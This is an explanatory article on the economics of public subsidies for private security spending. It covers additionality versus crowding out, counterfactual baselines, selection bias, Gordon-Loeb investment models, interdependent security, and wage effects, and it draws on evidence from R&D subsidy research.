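# Additionality and crowding out in government subsidies for private security

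## What it means for a subsidy to add to private security spending

Governments pay part of the security costs of many private organizations, for example by funding cameras and reinforced doors for places of worship or helping companies protect their computers. Such a subsidy can buy protection that would not otherwise exist, or it can replace money the recipient would have spent anyway. Economists call the first result additionality and the second crowding out. An auditor may struggle to tell them apart, because in both cases the recipient has bought the equipment and has an invoice for it.

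Suppose a firm plans to spend $10 million of its own money on security this year, and a government agency gives it $4 million for the purpose. If the firm spends $14 million in total, it has spent its own $10 million as planned and added the whole grant. If it spends $12 million, it has cut its own spending by $2 million. If it spends $10 million, it has cut its own spending by $4 million, and the grant has in effect paid for whatever the firm did with the money it saved.

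The private response is the change in the firm's own spending per dollar of subsidy. The total effect is the change in total spending on the activity, including the subsidy, per dollar of subsidy. If S is the subsidy, P₀ is what the firm would have spent without it, and P₁ is what the firm spent of its own money with it, then the private response is (P₁ − P₀)/S and the total effect is (P₁ + S − P₀)/S. The total effect therefore equals 1 plus the private response.

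| Total spending | Firm's own spending | Private response | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million | $10 million | 0 | 1 |
| $12 million | $8 million | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $10 million | $6 million | −1 | 0 |

A private response of −1 is full crowding out, and anything between −1 and 0 is partial crowding out. In the bottom row, the whole grant is deadweight, meaning it pays for things the firm would have done anyway. Total spending could also exceed $14 million, which is crowding in. If the grant made a bigger project worthwhile and the firm raised its own spending to $11 million, the private response would be +0.25 and the total effect 1.25.

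Funders often hope to prevent crowding out with a matching grant, which pays a fixed share of eligible costs and leaves the rest to the recipient. The match alone does not do it. Henningsen, Hægeland and Møen (2012), in *Estimating the additionality of R&D subsidies using proposal evaluation data*, describe Norwegian research grants that required firms to cover at least half of a project's cost, and note that a firm can meet the condition while cutting research outside the project. The firm in the example could do the same. It declares an $8 million security project, pays half, and spends $2 million on everything else. Its own spending is $6 million, the match is in order, and the total is the $10 million it had planned all along. (Economic theory has a fair amount to say about which firms will do this.)

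### Two senses of "additionality"

Most measurements of additionality come from subsidies for research and development (R&D), which economists have studied since the 1950s. In that literature, "additionality" has two meanings, and the same result can count as a success under one and a failure under the other.

Henningsen and colleagues put the additionality of the Norwegian grants at 1.15, meaning that each extra unit of subsidy raised *total* research spending by 1.15 units, of which 0.15 was extra private spending. Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, use the word only for a rise in the firm's *own* spending. They pooled 598 estimates from earlier studies and found that a dollar of public support leads firms to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money. Measured as effects on total spending, the two results are 1.15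 and about 1.075.

The narrow sense also produces conclusions that sound contradictory. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016), an earlier study by Dimos and Pugh that pooled results from other studies, rejected crowding out but found no evidence of "substantial additionality". In *Effectiveness of R&D subsidies during the crisis* (2016), Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini show how such a conclusion arises. They compared research spending as a share of sales among manufacturers in five large European countries between 2007 and 2009, first with the subsidy included and then without it. Supported firms spent more than unsupported ones when the subsidy was included, but there was no systematic difference once it was removed. They conclude that the grants did not displace private money and that there was no additionality.

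That is the $14 million firm. Its private response of zero is a disappointment to a funder who hoped to draw out private money, but the funder still gets a full dollar of extra security for each dollar it pays. (One should not lean too hard on the exact zero. A difference too small for the statistics to pick up could hide some displacement.)

Many studies record which firms received a grant but not how large it was. Aristei and colleagues point out that such studies can test only for full crowding out. In the example, totals of $12 million and $14 million both exceed $10 million, but a researcher who does not know that the grant was $4 million cannot tell whether each grant dollar displaced fifty cents of private spending or none. A finding of "no effect" also means different things for grants and tax credits. For a grant, as Dimos and colleagues use the phrase, it means that the public money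 came on top of unchanged private spending. A tax credit reaches the firm after it has spent the money, so "no effect" means that the firm spent what it would have spent anyway, and the credit is a pure loss to the treasury.

### Why governments pay at all

Part of the harm from a breach falls on people outside the firm. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent expected losses of $600,000 to the firm and $900,000 to its customers and suppliers. The firm will decline it, even though it would prevent $1.5 million in total expected losses. *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* (2017) reports research which found that most organizations underinvest once this kind of harm is counted, and which held that governments are justified in considering regulation or incentives. The outside harm could be very large. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, modeled breaches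 at a regional utility and at a company that runs other firms' computer systems, and estimated losses greater than those from major natural disasters (FDD 2021). The attacks were hypothetical, so the results are better evidence of what is conceivable than of what is likely.

This reasoning supports paying only for safeguards that the firm would not buy for its own sake. Zúñiga-Vicente, Alonso-Borrego and colleagues (2014) write in *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment* that research subsidies should ideally support only projects that are socially desirable and would not otherwise go ahead, though they add that such projects are not simple to identify.

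### The counterfactual

The example assumed that the firm would have spent $10 million without the subsidy (P₀), but no real funder has that figure. What the recipient would have spent or done without the subsidy is the counterfactual, and every claim about additionality is a comparison with it. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's official guidance on appraising spending proposals, builds in this comparison beforehand by requiring each shortlist of options to include "business as usual", a forecast of what will happen if the proposal does not go ahead. An evaluator cannot observe the counterfactual afterwards either, because the firm did receive the money. Jaffe (2013), in *Performance Evaluation of Policies and Programmes*, compares a policy to a new drug, for which it is not enough that the patient gets better.

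The firm's own budget helps in estimating P₀, but a plan made in January is a poor guide to what the firm would have spent by December without the subsidy. An attack on a competitor might have led the firm to spend more, or a bad quarter might have led it to spend less. A firm that knows the funder wants new projects also has a reason to leave planned ones out of the budget it submits.

Last year's spending is a poor baseline for measuring what a subsidy adds, because the firm's spending might have changed without the subsidy. Suppose a firm spent $7 million on security last year, planned to spend $10 million this year because attacks were increasing, then received a $4 million grant and spent $12 million. A before-and-after comparison attributes the full $5 million increase to the grant, or $1.25 of added spending per grant dollar, which looks like crowding in. The grant actually raised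 spending by $2 million over the plan, or $0.50 per grant dollar. The other $2 million replaced money the firm would have spent on security itself.

### Selection

Evaluators therefore compare firms that received grants with firms that did not. This comparison has a selection problem because the two groups differ in ways that affect their security spending. Two separate choices produce these differences.

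A firm is most likely to apply for a subsidy when it has a good project ready, which is also when it would have spent more than usual anyway. The funder may then favor the applicants most likely to succeed. *Incentivising Innovation and Adoption of ICT* (Valbonesi and Biagi, 2016), a report for the European Commission on technology vouchers for small firms, calls one version of this cream-skimming. A selection committee that wants its program to look good has an incentive to back the firms with the best commercial prospects, even if the money makes no difference to them. It may also favor firms that have won public support before. A long list of successful projects is therefore weak evidence that the program achieved anything.

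Both choices make a subsidy look more effective than it is. If the firm in the example spends $12 million and an evaluator compares it with firms that never applied and spend $6 million, the apparent total effect is 1.5, three times the true effect.

The usual first remedy is to compare each firm with itself over several years, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms. It does not remove bias from timing, since firms tend to apply in the same years that they have their best projects. Henningsen and colleagues checked how much this matters in Norway, using the grades that expert panels gave each proposal. The grades differed a good deal between firms but little within the same firm over time, so following firms over time seemed to remove most of the bias. The researchers thought errors in the recorded subsidy amounts were a more serious problem, and that these errors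 made the grants look less effective than they were. Their check depends on how well the panels could judge a project's value to the firm, which they admit is uncertain.

Selection can also make a subsidy look less effective than it is. This seems quite likely in security, because a funder may deliberately seek out the weakest or most threatened applicants. Suppose it gives $4 million to a firm that would have spent $3 million, and the firm spends $7 million. Total spending rises by the full amount of the subsidy, an effect of 1, but the firm appears to be neglecting its security when compared with better-off neighbors that spend $10 million. The comparison may also be distorted because, as Klette, Møen and Griliches point out in *Do Subsidies to Commercial R&D Reduce Market Failures?*, a program's effects can spill over onto firms it did not support.

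### Spending, protection and habits

The discussion so far has concerned added spending, which evaluators call input additionality. A funder of security presumably cares more about output additionality, the protection that exists only because of the subsidy. The two can differ. Judging a subsidy by spending alone assumes constant returns to scale and a clear link from inputs to outputs, according to a teaching presentation by Gök published by fteval, an Austrian platform for the evaluation of research policy. Evaluators cannot be confident that either assumption holds for security. *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* reports one survey in which organizations found qualified security staff much harder to come by than funding. Where staff are scarce, an extra dollar may go into higher salaries for the same people.

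*Estimating policy mix effects* (NanaCheraa, Roper and Mole, 2023) found that R&D tax incentives had two to three times as large an effect on firms' inputs as on their outputs. The effect on spending was larger for low-productivity firms than for high-productivity ones, but the effect on results was smaller. A funder that ranked recipients by how much they added to their budgets could therefore favor the ones that achieved least with the money.

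Behavioral additionality, the remaining kind, is a change in how the firm operates. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* treats it as something to examine alongside extra spending and extra output, and Gök's definition requires the change to persist. Valbonesi and Biagi suggest asking recipients whether they would have achieved the same result without the voucher, at the same speed, scale and quality. Speed matters a lot in security. If a grant leads a firm to replace its passwords with hardware keys now instead of in two years, its spending over five years may not change. The firm is still better protected for those two years, but an evaluation of five-year spending would show no effect.

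These effects also appear at different times. Valbonesi and Biagi expect inputs to change within one or two years and outputs after three to five, with behavioral changes often later still. Evaluators mostly detect behavioral changes by asking recipients. In one English voucher program, firms said in 39 percent of cases that they could not have introduced the new product or process without the support. Such answers may be exaggerated, because recipients tend to remember effects as larger than they were and may hope for another voucher.

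### When success means that nothing happens

Output is difficult to measure for any subsidy, but research at least produces patents and products. With security, a year without incidents may be the result of effective protection or of luck. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one can observe that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation shows that it is secure. He mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

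Raw breach counts across many firms tend to give the misleading impression that security precautions lead to more breaches. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses and found that firms with more precautions reported more incidents. Many had presumably bought their defenses after an attack, or had them because they were attractive targets. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, show how simple statistics can likewise link higher security spending to more compromises. An evaluator who relied on such statistics could easily conclude that a security grant did harm.

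To estimate the causal effect of precautions on incidents, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which should affect a firm's incidents only through its precautions. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented official security guidance from 2017, well before the period in which they counted incidents. The estimated effect then reversed sign. For the riskiest firms, large ones with online sales and cloud services, adopting six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident within a year from 80 to 42 percent. This large effect calls for some caution because firms that follow a guidance document of more than 140 pages are probably careful in ways the survey did not count, which would make the precautions look more effective than they are. Incidents also included any attack the firm had to handle, successful or not, so the figures are not rates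 of theft or damage.

Incidents in that broad sense are common; 46 percent of the firms in the sample had one in a year. The breaches that worry governments most are rare, which makes it much harder to measure a subsidy's effect by counting them. If 100 firms each face a 2 percent yearly risk of a serious theft and a subsidy halves that risk, the expected number of thefts falls from two a year to one, a difference that chance alone often produces. A program to protect AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would have only a handful of recipients, so a count of thefts would be nearly useless for judging its effect.

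The remaining option is to inspect the defenses themselves, checking whether the firm has installed the safeguards and whether hired testers can get past them. Herley concedes that one can observe whether a system meets a defined list of goals. But no list covers every attack, so a firm can meet all of its goals and still lose its data to an attack that nobody thought to include.

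## When economic theory predicts that public money will displace private money

Economic theory predicts that a firm that can afford its own security will buy protection until another dollar spent on it would prevent less than a dollar of losses. A subsidy leads the firm to buy more only if it lowers what the firm pays for additional protection. Otherwise, the subsidy replaces money the firm would have spent anyway.

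### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, made this precise with a model that researchers still extend. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, adapts it to attacks that come in bursts. In the original model, a firm holds information that attackers may try to steal or damage. The firm knows the probability of an attack, the chance that an attack would succeed, and the loss that would follow. Multiplying the three gives its expected loss. Security spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each dollar achieves less than the one before, and no amount of money brings the chance to zero. The firm chooses the level of spending that minimizes the sum of its expected loss and its security costs.

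In one of the model's two families of formulas, the expected loss after spending z is vL/(1 + αz)^β, where vL is the expected loss with no further spending, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. If vL is 100, α is 0.1 and β is 1, with money in millions of dollars, the expected loss is 100/(1 + 0.1z).

The first $10 million of security spending halves the expected loss to $50 million, and the next $10 million lowers it only to $33.3 million. Once the firm has spent z million dollars, one more dollar prevents 10/(1 + 0.1z)² dollars of expected loss. The firm stops spending when this amount falls to one dollar, which happens when 1 + 0.1z = √10. It therefore spends $21.6 million, which leaves an expected loss of $31.6 million.

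A firm that stops there is not being negligent. Gordon and Loeb prove that, for both of their families of formulas, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the original expected loss, or 25 percent when β is 1. They acknowledge that their model assumes the firm cares only about average outcomes, the firm cannot affect how often attackers try, and the loss is not catastrophic. They did not intend it for national assets. The example therefore indicates the direction in which different subsidies push a firm, but its dollar figures are only illustrative.

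### Three ways of paying half

Suppose a government offers to pay half of the firm's security costs. The result depends on which half.

| Subsidy | Total spending | Cost to the state | Firm's own spending | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 0 | 21.6 | |
| Half of the first 20 | 21.6 | 10 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Half of all spending | 34.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 0.75 |
| Half of spending above 21.6 | 34.7 | 6.6 | 28.2 | 2 |
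| Half of spending above a reported 15 | 34.7 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 1.33 |

*Millions of dollars, except the total effect.*

Paying half of the first $20 million adds nothing, because the firm was going to spend more than that anyway and still pays full price for anything beyond it. The state's $10 million is all deadweight, even though the program looks like a matching grant and the firm has paid its half. The grant can increase spending only if the cap is higher than what the firm would spend unaided. With a cap at $30 million, the firm would spend $30 million, the state would pay $15 million, and the total effect would be 0.56. The same capped grant can therefore be quite effective for a small firm even if it is useless for a large one.

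If the state pays half of the firm's security spending, each additional dollar of security costs the firm only 50 cents. The firm keeps spending until another dollar prevents only 50 cents of loss, which happens at $34.7 million. Total security spending rises by $13.1 million, but the state pays $17.4 million because it also covers half of the original $21.6 million. The firm's own spending falls by $4.3 million.

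Paying half of the spending above $21.6 million gives the firm the same incentive to spend up to $34.7 million but costs the state only $6.6 million. Each public dollar brings an extra private dollar, so the total effect is 2.

This last design depends on the funder knowing the true baseline, which the firm has an incentive to understate. If the firm persuades the funder that it would have spent only $15 million, the state pays $9.9 million. The lie costs the treasury $3.3 million and doesn't change the level of protection. A suspicious funder might set the baseline high to be safe, but setting it too high can do more harm. Above about $27 million, the firm would have to spend so much at full price before the subsidy starts that it does better to ignore the offer and stay at $21.6 million.

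A firm can also relabel other spending as security without changing its baseline. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, raises this possibility for the US research tax credit, where the authorities were disallowing 20 to 30 percent of claimed spending each year. Security spending is probably at least as hard to distinguish from ordinary computer maintenance as research is from other spending.

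In contract theory, the $3.3 million is an informational rent, a payment the firm can extract because it knows something the funder does not. Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, use this idea to explain why some firms add less research per unit of subsidy than others. Firms that are good at turning research into products already invest close to the amount that is best for them, and the funder cannot easily tell how close. In data on 43,650 British firms, they found no significant effect of subsidies on research spending among large, old and research-intensive firms, which received more than 80 percent of the money. By the same reasoning, a subsidy to a large company with a mature security department would be unlikely to add much to the company's security spending.

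### How large a subsidy should be

The calculation so far includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose a breach costs society as a whole, including the firm, four times what it costs the firm alone. The best total spending, z, is then $53.2 million, which minimizes 400/(1 + 0.1z) + z. Because the firm bears a quarter of the loss, it will choose this amount only if it also pays 25 cents of the next dollar spent, which requires a 75 percent match.

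A match on all spending would cost the state $39.9 million, and a match only above the true baseline would cost $23.7 million. The last part of the increase is worth much less than the first. The 50 percent match, which stops at $34.7 million, achieves about three-quarters of the possible saving to society. Nobody knows the true multiple, but an error in estimating it would lose fairly little of that saving.

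A high total effect also does not mean that the money was well spent. In the other family of formulas that Gordon and Loeb study, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a sensible firm does not try. Suppose, using one of their settings, that a firm could lose $400,000 and an attack would have an 80 percent chance of success, for an expected loss of $320,000. The firm spends nothing on its own. If the government pays half, spending rises to about $160,000, all of it additional, for a total effect of 2. But this spending reduces the firm's expected loss by only about $96,000, so the subsidy wastes money unless breaches hurt outsiders at least two-thirds as much as they hurt the firm.

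The model also assumes that the firm buys the most useful safeguards first. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarizes a later model by Gordon and colleagues in which government incentives work well only if firms choose the best mix of security measures and are willing to spend more. A matching subsidy that covers only equipment can fail to produce the best mix if the firm lacks someone to watch the alarms.

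### When even a lump sum adds

A lump sum is a fixed payment that does not grow with the firm's spending. In the basic model it adds nothing, because the firm cuts its own contribution by the same amount. (If the grant is larger than the firm's whole security budget and the firm can spend it on nothing else, some of it has to be additional.)

A grant displaces less private money if the firm cannot raise all it wants to spend on security. Suppose the firm wants to spend $21.6 million but can find only $12 million, because lenders will not accept security improvements as collateral. At that level, another dollar of security would prevent about $2.07 of losses. A grant of $5 million would raise spending to $17 million, for a total effect of 1. A larger grant of $15 million would displace some private money, because the firm would stop at $21.6 million and take back $5.4 million of its own, for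 a total effect of 0.64.

The argument holds only if the firm is short of money for security in particular. A congregation that cannot afford a guard often cannot afford to repair its roof either. If a grant pays for the guard, the congregation may spend some of the money it had set aside for locks on the roof. Total spending on security would then rise, but by less than the grant.

Ugur and Trushin report that researchers most often explain additionality by a shortage of finance, but they consider this explanation insufficient. Finance is scarcest during recessions and for basic research, yet studies disagree about whether subsidies add much in those cases. They attribute this to firms' dislike of uncertain returns. A firm that could not have raised the money for a project may still not want it at a subsidized price because the returns are too uncertain. The same could happen with security,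 where returns are very uncertain.

A lump sum can also work when a safeguard has a large fixed cost. Suppose a firm can begin to protect its information only after building a separate facility for $50 million. If it builds, the facility, a further $21.6 million of security and the remaining expected loss total $103.2 million. The expected loss from doing nothing is $100 million, so the firm spends nothing. A $5 million grant, paid only if the firm builds the facility, makes building the better choice. Total spending then rises from zero to $71.6 million, a total effect of more than $14 per dollar of grant.

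But if the facility costs $40 million, the firm would build it without help, and the same $5 million produces no additional investment. A funder would have trouble telling the two applications apart. Fixed-cost projects thus offer both the best and the worst returns on public money, so an average over many of them is hard to interpret.

Gordon and Loeb concede that their results depend on there being no new fixed costs, and that a large enough fixed cost would stop a firm from investing at all. They defend the assumption by treating the spending as an addition to existing defenses. The assumption fits less well where firms must buy security in steps. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, adapt the model to a planned Japanese scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars and requires outside certification for the top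 two ranks. Under such a scheme, a slightly larger subsidy may change nothing or may move a firm up a whole rank.

### When one firm's security depends on another's

A grant to one firm can change how much other firms spend on security. Whether they spend more or less depends largely on whether a firm's own defenses protect it from threats that reach it through someone else.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, begin with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of losing a plane to a bomb in its own baggage. It also has a 10 percent chance of losing one to a bag transferred from the other airline, if that airline does not screen. Nobody rechecks transferred bags. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. (The probabilities are absurdly high to keep the arithmetic easy.)

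If the other airline screens, screening saves an airline 20 percent of 1,000, or 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline does not screen, screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs, because in a tenth of the cases where screening would have stopped a bomb, a transferred bag destroys the plane anyway. Each airline therefore wants to screen only if the other does, so it is stable for both to screen or for neither to.

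Suppose neither airline screens, and the government gives one of them a subsidy of 6. Screening now costs that airline 179, which is less than 180, so it screens whatever the other does. The other airline then screens without a subsidy. Total spending rises by 370 for a public outlay of 6. However, if the airlines had already expected each other to screen, both would have done so anyway, and the whole 6 would be deadweight. The counterfactual therefore depends on what each airline believes about the other, which does not appear in their accounts.

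The leverage shrinks in a large network. In Kunreuther and Heal's computer version, an intruder who enters through one unprotected machine can damage all the others. With the same numbers, each unprotected neighbor reduces the value of protecting oneself by a tenth, from 200 to 180 to 162, until a firm with nine unprotected neighbors gains only 77.5 from protection. A firm facing a cost of 185 will join unaided only when all its neighbors have protection, so a funder would have to bring in nine firms out of ten before the last one followed. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) prove in *Modeling interdependent risks* that the smallest group whose investment brings in everyone else is also the cheapest to induce to invest, though that group may include most of the industry.

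Vaccination works in the opposite direction. A vaccine protects against infection from other people, so people have less reason to get vaccinated when more of those around them already have been. Subsidizing vaccination for some people therefore reduces vaccination among others. Kunreuther and Heal also cite a model of fire departments by Orszag and Stiglitz in which more public protection tends to reduce what homeowners spend on their own. Whether real police forces and flood defenses have this effect is an empirical question.

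Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when firms share a system, whether public money displaces private money depends on how the firms' efforts combine. Suppose firm A would pay for 10 units of effort if it maintained the system alone, and firm B would pay for 6.

If the security of the system depends on the sum of their efforts, A supplies all 10 units and B supplies none. If the government then pays B to supply 4 units, A cuts its own effort to 6, because it still wants a total of 10. The subsidy has displaced 4 of A's units, but an evaluator who looked only at B would report that all 4 subsidized units were additional. The same free riding occurs when only the best effort counts, as when two firms look for the same flaw and only one needs to find it.

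If the system is only as secure as its weakest member, neither firm gains from doing more than the other, so each will probably supply 6 units. A subsidy to A achieves nothing, because A is already willing to do more but has no reason to while B stays at 6. If a subsidy persuades B to supply 8 units, A will raise its effort to 8 without payment. The funder therefore gets the most additional effort by subsidizing the firm that cares least about security, although this has the awkward effect of rewarding its lack of concern.

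Better security technology can make free riding worse. In one version of the network model in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), some firms stop investing when the available protection improves, because they can rely on the firms that still buy it. A government that pays to develop a better security tool could therefore reduce the number of firms that buy protection.

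Attackers choose their targets, whereas the reasoning so far treats the danger like a disease or an accident. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar choosing among ten identical houses. If one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the risk for each of the others rises from one in ten to one in nine, which makes alarms slightly more attractive to them. A subsidy for one house can therefore raise spending by its neighbors, which would count as crowding in, even though it may not prevent any burglaries.

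Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, applies similar reasoning to computer attackers who pick whichever target promises the highest return. Bono argues that firms will then spend too much on private defenses, which partly just send the attacker elsewhere, and too little on sharing information about attacks, which helps everyone detect them. The usual worry, by contrast, is that firms spend too little on everything. Bono's claim rests on economic reasoning that goes beyond the formal model, which covers only one defender and one attacker, so it is better treated as a plausible conjecture. If it is right, a grant that adds a full dollar of private defense per public dollar could still be worth less than one that adds a smaller amount to shared detection.

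Hidden protection avoids this problem because a thief cannot tell which cars carry a concealed tracking device, so each device makes stealing any car riskier. Kunreuther and Heal cite research finding that buyers of one such device, LoJack, received less than a tenth of its total benefit. Private demand for such devices will therefore be far too low, and a subsidy has a good chance of paying for devices that nobody would otherwise have bought.

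These reactions also distort comparisons with unsubsidized rivals. Such comparisons overstate the grant's effect if the rivals cut their spending because of the grant, and understate it if the rivals raise their spending because attackers have moved on to them.

### When the money goes into higher pay

Even when spending rises, the money may buy less than it seems to. Spending on research is roughly the number of researchers multiplied by their pay. If a subsidy leads every firm to look for more researchers and no more exist, pay rises until the money is used up, and the amount of research stays the same. Romer distinguishes this from the usual concern about additionality, since firms may spend a full extra dollar per dollar of subsidy and still produce no additional research.

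In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US wage data to find that government research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, particularly in occupations close to defense. Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11 percent relative to the size of the economy during the military build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also raises costs for firms that received no subsidy, so public money can crowd out their research too.

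A modest rise in pay can have such a large effect because it applies to existing staff as well as new ones. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a match on all spending raised the firm's budget from $21.6 million to $34.7 million. Suppose the whole budget is spent on staff and a national program of such matches raises their pay by 10 percent. The $34.7 million now buys what $31.6 million used to buy. The real increase is $9.9 million instead of $13.1 million, because about a quarter of the apparent addition has gone into higher pay, and the total effect falls from 0.75 to 0.57.

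Later studies found that rising wages were a smaller problem. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of research wages. When the share it covered rose by 10 percent, wages rose by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. Thomson and Jensen (2013) compared 25 OECD countries and found that research employment responded to subsidies at least as strongly as earlier studies had found for research spending. They saw no evidence that rising wages had seriously distorted the earlier results. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10 percent increase in government-financed research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately financed research in the same industry or firm. In another version of the paper, they add that the increase reflects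 more research jobs and not only higher labor costs.

These results disagree only partly, because they all allow some of the money to go into wages. How much probably depends on how quickly new people can enter the occupation. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) report in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* that the supply of research workers in the United States responds weakly to pay. They also argue that established firms hire researchers partly to keep them away from competitors. A subsidized firm could do the same with security staff, in which case a smaller firm would lose what the subsidized firm gained.

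The theory suggests that security subsidies will affect equipment and staff differently. Manufacturers can make more cameras and hardware keys fairly quickly, so a grant for these should mostly buy more of them. Specialists who can defend a network against a foreign intelligence service take years to train, so when a program suddenly tries to hire them, their market looks more like the one for physicists in 1980 than the one for researchers in general. For research, Romer proposed paying for training as well as hiring, which takes longer but increases the number of trained people.

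### Waiting for aid

A subsidy can also change spending before it begins. Suppose a firm is considering a $4 million upgrade that would prevent $1.5 million of expected losses a year. It would normally buy the upgrade now. But if it sees an 80 percent chance that the government will start paying half the cost of new upgrades next year, waiting saves it an average of $1.6 million, slightly more than the $1.5 million it expects to lose in the meantime, so it waits. When the program opens, the firm applies with a project it has not started, and the subsidy appears to have caused an investment that the prospect of the subsidy had delayed.

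A subsidy that covers only new purchases encourages firms to delay security upgrades until it starts. The funder could remove this incentive by also paying for upgrades that firms have already bought, but that money would be deadweight because those upgrades are already in place. Keeping the plan secret until it starts would avoid both problems, but legislatures are not good at keeping plans secret.

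Firms have reasons to delay security spending even when they don't expect a subsidy. According to the University of Maryland, a 2015 article by Gordon, Loeb and colleagues treats security spending as a real option, an investment a firm can make now or keep open for later. They argue that firms that share information about threats are less inclined to put off important investments. Their argument is about waiting for information rather than money, but a small chance of a grant is enough to keep a hesitating firm waiting.

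A baseline can also give a firm a reason to cut its security spending before a subsidy begins. Suppose the firm in the Gordon-Loeb example learns that next year the government will pay half of any spending above this year's level. If it cuts this year's spending from $21.6 million to $15 million, its expected losses and security costs together rise by $1.8 million, but it collects an extra $3.3 million in subsidy next year. Unlike falsely reporting a $15 million baseline, the cut weakens the firm's defenses for a year. If society's losses are four times the firm's, the expected damage from that year rises by $33.5 million. Using an average of several earlier years as the baseline would weaken the incentive, because a cut in any one year would lower the baseline by less.

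Firms may also expect government help after a breach. If the firm believes that the government would cover 40 percent of its losses, it acts as though its expected loss were 60/(1 + 0.1z) and spends $14.5 million instead of $21.6 million. The expectation of help displaces $7.1 million of private security spending before the government has paid anything, and possibly without the government ever having promised to pay.

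## Comparisons of firms with and without research subsidies

Most of the evidence on additionality comes from research subsidies, which have much in common with security subsidies. Research benefits outsiders who build on it, just as a firm's security protects its customers and suppliers, and the costs of both are hard to verify. In *The impact of R&D policies*, a survey published by the Finnish research institute Labore, Fornaro (2026) describes a study of Chinese firms in which tax incentives raised research spending but also led firms to relabel other spending as research.

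Research funders also know less than the firms they support. Ugur and Trushin (2018) write in *Asymmetric information and heterogeneous effects of R&D subsidies* that the British agency Innovate UK can see how much an applicant plans to spend, but not how hard the firm will work or how productive its researchers are. The application form asks why private finance may not be available, and the agency has to rely largely on the applicant's answer.

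The parallel is weaker for the firm's returns, because research earns revenue whereas security avoids losses. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) describes a firm that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next one would earn less than it costs to finance. A publicly funded project can make other projects more attractive, which could lead the firm to spend more of its own money. The firm can reuse the laboratory, its staff learn things that are useful elsewhere, and a government contract may signal future government purchases.

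Only some of these effects apply to security. A team hired to protect one system can often protect a second more cheaply, but in the Gordon-Loeb model each safeguard makes the next one less valuable. David and colleagues also note that a research grant may reassure investors and so lower the firm's cost of raising money. A security grant seems unlikely to do that, and might even make investors suspect that the firm has a problem. The research results therefore probably overstate how much private spending a security subsidy would prompt.

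One difference, however, suggests that security subsidies crowd out less private spending than research subsidies do. Wallsten recounts in *The R&D Boondoggle* that in 1992 congressional auditors noted the Defense Department's relatively low rate of turning funded projects into commercial products, and asked whether it should put more emphasis on commercialization. A program manager could satisfy such critics by funding projects that firms would have paid for themselves. Security programs have no product sales to report, so their managers are under less pressure to show commercial results.

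### Building a comparison group

The most common way to build a comparison group is matching. A researcher pairs each subsidized firm with an unsubsidized firm of similar size, age and industry, and uses the second firm's spending to estimate what the first would have spent without the subsidy. If there are too many characteristics to match one by one, the researcher uses them to estimate each firm's probability of receiving a subsidy, and pairs firms with similar probabilities.

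Matching assumes that nothing missing from the data affects both whether a firm gets a subsidy and how much it spends. In security, a narrow escape from an attack could lead a firm to apply for a grant and also to spend more of its own money. If the escape isn't in the data, matching would wrongly attribute the extra spending to the grant.

Difference-in-differences compares changes in spending instead of levels. For example, a firm might spend $7 million on security one year, then receive a $4 million grant and spend $8 million of its own the next. If similar firms without grants raised their spending from $6 million to $9 million, the method assumes that the subsidized firm would also have added $3 million without the grant, for a total of $10 million. Its own spending is $2 million below that, so the private response to the $4 million grant is −0.5.

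Comparing changes in spending between subsidized and unsubsidized firms removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as better management, but it assumes that their spending would have followed the same trend without the subsidy. David and colleagues point out that firms often do preparatory research to qualify for a government contract. Their spending therefore rises before the award, and a before-and-after comparison will miss part of the effect.

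Researchers can also use an instrumental variable, as in the Israeli study of security precautions. Here it has to change a firm's chance of receiving a subsidy without affecting its spending in any other way. The researcher then looks only at the differences in subsidy that come from this source. The data can show that a variable predicts subsidies, but they cannot show that it has no other connection with spending, so the researcher has to argue for that. (Awarding some grants at random would remove most of these difficulties, as Wallsten notes, but policymakers tend to dismiss the idea as unrealistic.)

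### Full displacement in an American program

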